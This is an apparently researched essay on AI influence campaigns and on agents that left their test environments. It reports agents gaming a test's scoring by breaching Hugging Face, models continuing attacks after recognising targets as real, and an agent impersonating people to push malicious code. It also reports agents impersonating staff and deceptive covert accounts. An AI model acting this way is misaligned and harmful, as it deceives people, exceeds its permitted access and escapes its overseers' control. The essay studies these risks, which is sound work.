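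The experiment drew severe ethical objections. Its subjects had not agreed to take part, and some received invented testimony about rape and abuse. The forum's moderators learned of it only from the researchers. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Reddit's chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action, and the university opened an investigation.

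The reaction will probably discourage anyone from repeating the experiment. That leaves a gap in the evidence, because researchers who ask for consent cannot easily measure how strangers respond to an AI that hides what it is. Dozens of AI accounts took part in a well-moderated forum for four months, and the moderators apparently did not know until the researchers told them. This is the firmest finding from Zurich, although it was a by-product of the experiment.

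### Identity checks and removals

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI may never reach the people it is supposed to persuade, because platforms require accounts to pass identity checks. They expect these checks to become stricter as AI improves.

So far, the checks have made fake accounts harder to run but have not prevented them. The platform aimed at Malaysia prepared each account with a period of ordinary-looking activity and regularly changed its internet address. The Chinese group that complained about data centres studied how Facebook detects coordination, and planned to give its accounts believable daily lives and keep spares in reserve. Other operators appear to buy existing accounts or pages. One Facebook page that posed as a Kenyan news outlet was originally called "Farmtown5", which suggested to OpenAI that the campaign had acquired it from someone else.

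A check that required a passport and a live face scan would be a much greater obstacle to an independent agent than to a person using AI, because the person could pass the check and then let the AI write every word. The agent would have to find somebody willing to lend it an identity, and that person might later reveal the arrangement.

Platforms also remove accounts after they have started posting. The operators of the campaign against Takaichi reported losing almost 200 accounts in the first few days. X suspended a group of accounts that spread false claims about ChatGPT, apparently without help from OpenAI. These accounts had few or no followers and only a few posts each, and many had posted similar complaints, which probably made them easy to find. All the Zurich accounts that the forum's moderators listed are now suspended too, according to Retraction Watch.

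Influence campaigns are harder to remove when they operate in private. Carl Miller of the think tank Demos told CJR in 2024 that he expected the more powerful influence to happen in private groups and individual conversations, where moderators cannot see it. An operator might befriend people in a Facebook group and then move to WhatsApp or Signal. Miller also thought that successful campaigns would flatter people and confirm their grievances instead of trying to change their minds with convincing fakes.

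Malicious users without an audience of their own can still try to reduce an opponent's by reporting the opponent to platforms. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described provoking a dissident, Hui Bo, into angry replies on X and then filing thousands of complaints about them. The user also claimed to have created dozens of accounts that imitated Hui's. OpenAI could not confirm who sent the complaints, but it found that X had restricted Hui's account and that impostors appeared in searches for his name.

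AI companies can ban a user or refuse to help, but only on systems they control. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Takaichi, and the same user later asked it to edit a report showing that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The user's other reports described Chinese models running on the operators' own computers, where no developer can switch them off.

### Limited attention

AI writes a growing share of social media posts, according to research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, but people have no more time to read them. Suppose a site carries 100,000 posts a day and its users read posts a million times a day, so the average post has ten readers. If AI adds another 100,000 posts a day and people read no more, the average falls to five.

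This hurts each post, but flooding a site would still work if platforms distributed attention equally, because an operator who wrote all the new posts would have half of the site's attention. Platforms distribute attention unequally, as the two tweets with 57 and 150,000 views show. New accounts without followers get much less than an equal share, and they compete for it with other people's AI accounts.

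A crowd of unknown accounts is therefore a poor substitute for an established audience on most platforms. It should do better where attention is easier to get, such as in a forum that invites replies, in the comments under a popular post, or on an obscure subject that hardly anyone else has written about.

### Whether labels help

Most of the evidence suggests that people don't ignore messages once they know that AI wrote them. Chen and colleagues had their chatbot introduce itself as an AI to some participants and as a human to others. The difference in effect between the two versions was 0.00 on a five-point scale immediately afterward and 0.018 after five weeks. The margin of error on the immediate difference is about 0.065, compared with a total effect of 0.363, so the experiment could have missed a small reduction but not a large one. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gallegos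 and others that also found no reduction when messages were labelled as AI-generated.

But these experiments tested labels on people who were going to read the message anyway. A label could matter more earlier, when a stranger decides whether to answer. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a political campaign had contacted them, through either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and it reports a penalty for using AI. People may respond differently to a real message. The low response to the advertisements on Meta, which openly invited people to talk with a chatbot, also fits the idea that a label discourages people from answering, but there was no matching advertisement for a conversation with a person.

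Labels also work only if the operator is honest or detection is reliable. Several of the covert campaigns tried to disguise their AI-written text, for example by removing the long dashes that many readers associate with ChatGPT. In one article on a Ghanaian news site, removing the dashes garbled a sentence. A labelling rule might reduce how many people reply to a law-abiding campaign's chatbot, but the accounts most likely to deceive people would carry no label.

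## What AI agents have done on the open internet

An agent with no audience can still do harm by breaking into computers, but the first agents to attract attention online did not do this. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from 4chan's politics board and set it to post there by itself. It wrote about 15,000 posts in a day. In 2023 an anonymous user gave ChaosGPT, an agent built on OpenAI's models, the goal of destroying humanity. It only looked up powerful nuclear weapons and posted threats on Twitter. Both cases fit the one-more-user argument, because the 4chan board was already notorious for abuse and people were already reading about bombs, but the cases of 2026 are a harder test of that argument.

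### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack by launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

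The agents were trying to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 exercises, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. It also reports that 93 per cent of the exercises the agents discussed were among those 198. Some exercises had no solution because of a mistake in the test. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI says its version of the test did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

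The attack moved quickly. An agent posted the first message on the evening of 8 July, and on 10 July another found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed online. Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers release private data. By that afternoon, agents were running their own commands on the servers, and a day later they had administrator-level control of several groups of machines.

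Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system that uses AI to pick out serious alerts. Luck may also have helped, because the attack had already slowed after a large batch of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July. The investigators could not establish why the runs ended. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already cancelled the stolen credentials when OpenAI asked it to.

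The known harm was modest for such a deep intrusion. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and data. It had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials. Some agents also copied private test data to a public page. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* reports that OpenAI told outsiders that agents had used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read data. Inside OpenAI, agents took control of a research cluster, though the company says customer data was not affected.

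An employee who helped reconstruct the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The small amount of damage is therefore weak evidence about what the same agents could have done if somebody had told them to destroy or sell what they found.

### Anthropic's three victims

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation's systems, and three organisations were affected in total. The models were told that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic and a testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the connection open.

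In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the company as real in all four runs, but it did not stop in any. In another run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped on its own. None of these runs involved anything like the Hugging Face swarm.

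In the remaining run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers download from. The library's security systems removed it after about an hour, but it had already run on 15 computers. One belonged to a security company that Claude had not known about. The software sent back the company's credentials, which Claude used to get further into the company's systems.

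Claude needed an email account before it could publish anything, and it needed a phone number to open one. It could not find a free number, and its several attempts to get money for one failed. It then found an email provider that did not require a phone number. Identity checks and a lack of money, two of the ordinary limits on an agent, delayed Claude until it found one service with looser rules.

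Anthropic says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own, and regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This account is more convincing for the runs in which Claude thought everything was simulated than for the four in which it recognised that a company was real and continued. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 should have behaved better, whether or not it thought its surroundings were real.

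Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is a poor estimate of how often agents with internet access would attack outsiders, because most of Anthropic's hacking tests had no connection to the internet.

### The maintainer who refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access on purpose. It also had the developers' misuse filters switched off so that it could measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

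Mythos 5's rate of one in five is high, but its runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and accounts that later agents found and reused. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained effort.

That agent tried to slip malicious code into software that the public uses. It researched the software's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code examined it safely on an isolated machine.

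AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended every run within an hour. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow and people's vigilance decided the outcome.

In this case, an AI outside the laboratory posed as several unrelated people, as a forum commenter had imagined in 2014, to persuade someone whose job includes rejecting bad code. The attempt failed. Participants in the persuasion experiments had much less reason to be suspicious, so the refusal does not contradict those results. It suggests that being persuasive helps an AI little when the listener can inspect what it is offering.

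### Cases since October

The July incidents all happened in tests run by AI companies or a government, but a smaller operator caused one in October. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), a Hungarian report based on BleepingComputer's coverage, describes a break-in at the American software company WorkOS. A security researcher was testing ARTEX, an AI tool that looks for security flaws by itself, when it began working outside the environment he had set up. It entered an old internal application at WorkOS and downloaded customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers, along with parts of sales and support conversations.

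The first confirmed access was on 25 October. On 30 October, after the mass download had finished, an employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system. The researcher came forward, said it had been an accident, and told WorkOS that he had deleted the data without sharing it. WorkOS and an outside firm confirmed that his tool was responsible, but nobody has published how it got out.

In the other October case, Trajectory Labs, a research company, tested what about 40 agents would do when they could not succeed. It asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and told them never to give up. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language account by AndreyEx that also relies on BleepingComputer, reports that the agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, which runs the problem set, for administrators' passwords and grading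 records, and that some posed as Epoch's staff.

Epoch set up a decoy for the agents and a channel for writing to its employees. In three hours, the decoy received 36,411 requests and the employees received 487 messages. When Trajectory Labs moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents noticed and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

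### How long nobody noticed

| Agents | First known action | Noticed | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, at Hugging Face | 9 July | by 13 July | Hugging Face's monitoring |
| OpenAI's, inside OpenAI | 8 July | 19 July | OpenAI's security alert |
| Anthropic's | April | 24 July | Anthropic, reading old records |
| AISI's | 25 July | 28 July | AISI's security team |
| ARTEX, at WorkOS | 25 October | 30 October | A WorkOS employee |

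The dates for OpenAI cover only the second outbreak, which makes the company look better. According to OpenAI's own timeline, agents left notes for each other on 12 May and reached the internet on 26 May. One OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related fault in July did not learn of its significance. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing before Anthropic told them.

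People also do things online that nobody notices, but these operators had complete records of their agents' actions and in most cases were not reading them. OpenAI says that its usual monitoring, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It calculated this afterwards, using an improved system and knowing what to look for.

The public record is also incomplete. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents caused harm their operators had not intended. The list is kept by Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems. Half of the incidents took 70 days or more to become public, and only 12 per cent of the disclosures named the exact model and version. Two more cases became public in September.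 Willing (2026), in *The Next CX Security Risk May Be the AI Agent*, reports that Anthropic disclosed another intrusion during a test, and ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* mentions an OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research.

Even the best-documented case has gaps. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. This excluded the earlier messages and the later break-ins at OpenAI itself. The investigators had six days to cover more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on AI to read most of them, and they warn that it often made mistakes.

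### Could people have done it?

One competent person could have carried out most of these break-ins. Anthropic's models used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, and WorkOS had left an old application reachable when it should not have been.

The attack on Hugging Face took more skill. OpenAI says that the agents found and combined several previously unknown flaws in its own systems and in Hugging Face's. Few internet users could do that, and most criminals could not, but governments and the best criminal groups can, and sometimes do. The attack's steps followed a known sequence. Elastic, which sells software for detecting attacks, calls the path "familiar", and a commenter on Hugging Face's site wrote that the attack used only techniques that professional security testers had already used by hand. The agents seem to have been about as skilled as a good professional team, so the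 average internet user is a poor comparison.

Human attackers have also done far more damage. In 2025, according to WorkOS, attackers stole access credentials from a chatbot supplier and used them to take data from more than 700 connected customer systems, including those of Google and Cloudflare. People have also succeeded at something close to what AISI's agent attempted. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping to maintain XZ Utils, a program included in many versions of Linux, while other accounts pressed the original maintainer to hand over more control. In 2024, versions containing hidden malicious code were released before a Microsoft engineer noticed it.

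Jia Tan had a record of useful work going back years, while AISI's agent had three days and some new accounts. Human attackers may have the advantage of patience for now, since the agents in these tests stopped when their runs ended.

### Speed

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 separate actions over roughly 108 hours, an average of one every 22 seconds. A person entering one command a minute for eight hours a day would need 37 working days to match that, so nine people could have entered the same number of commands in the same four and a half days.

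However, the nine would also have to decide what each command should be, which is harder than typing it. The 17,600 actions are only those that Hugging Face could recover, and they leave out most of the work that led up to the attack. A professional team might have needed weeks for it, though nobody has tested this. The requests to Epoch's decoy are less impressive, because they arrived at about three a second and any simple program can send requests faster than that.

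Ordinary malicious software has long been able to spread quickly and in large numbers. In 2017, the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers within a few days without any AI. A worm repeats its author's instructions and fails where they don't work, but when one of the agents failed, it or another agent tried something else.

### Numbers and coordination

Agents breached three organisations in six of Anthropic's runs, so an agent can break into a badly defended system without help from other agents. The number of agents mattered more at Hugging Face, where Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a long time.

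Part of the reason is that agents took risks for each other. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others and had some recruit agents that were nearly out of time. The recruiters persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances on the test but give the other agents useful information. A criminal gang would have trouble persuading people to make a similar sacrifice.

A human gang also could not have grown so fast. After one agent posted its discovery on 11 July, hundreds abandoned what they were doing and joined the attack within hours. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon took part. All of them could use the discovery at once, whereas a human organiser would have had to find, pay and trust several hundred trained hackers.

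This is the best evidence so far that copies of an AI will cooperate, which Karnofsky's argument from numbers assumes. It is stronger evidence than cooperation among agents built to work as a team, because these agents had different tasks and OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. OpenAI suspects that they learned to cooperate during training in which it let agents work together.

The cooperation was also clumsy. Agents got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause and duplicated work. Some refused to join, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. Wijk and colleagues cannot tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. In the period studied, the group never achieved its aim of fooling the scoring program.

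OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because the attack was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". The attack could spread because agents were ready to accept orders from peers they didn't know. A defender could exploit this by posting false orders, though none seems to have tried it in July.

### Resources an ordinary user lacks

The agents at Hugging Face had a great deal of computing power that someone else paid for. OpenAI says the agents mainly responsible had used a very large amount of reasoning. It does not give the cost of the attack, but Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI service just to analyse the records, which OpenAI supplied free. A person with a $20 subscription could not launch tens of thousands of agents, and neither could most criminal groups. The agents did use a few outside computers, but the attack shrank when a large batch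 of runs ended, which suggests that they still depended on OpenAI to run.

The public also could not use the same systems. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that an unreleased model did most of the work and GPT-5.6 Sol did roughly 5 per cent. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did. Both companies are vouching for their own products, but AISI also stresses that its conditions don't reflect the models people can buy.

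Such safeguards can also hinder victims. Leading commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. This partly supports the argument that people will have AI too, though Hugging Face is an AI company with the staff and machines to do this at short notice.

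A well-organised human group can use both people and agents. The Hacker News' *The Kill Chain Is Obsolete When Your AI Agent Is the Threat* (2026) describes a spying campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, in which a state-backed group used an AI coding agent against 30 targets. The agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The humans supplied the purpose and the choice of victims, which the July agents lacked.

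The break-in at WorkOS took one researcher, one tool and a neglected application, not a swarm of agents or a developer's computing budget. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to match the abilities of its July agents soon.
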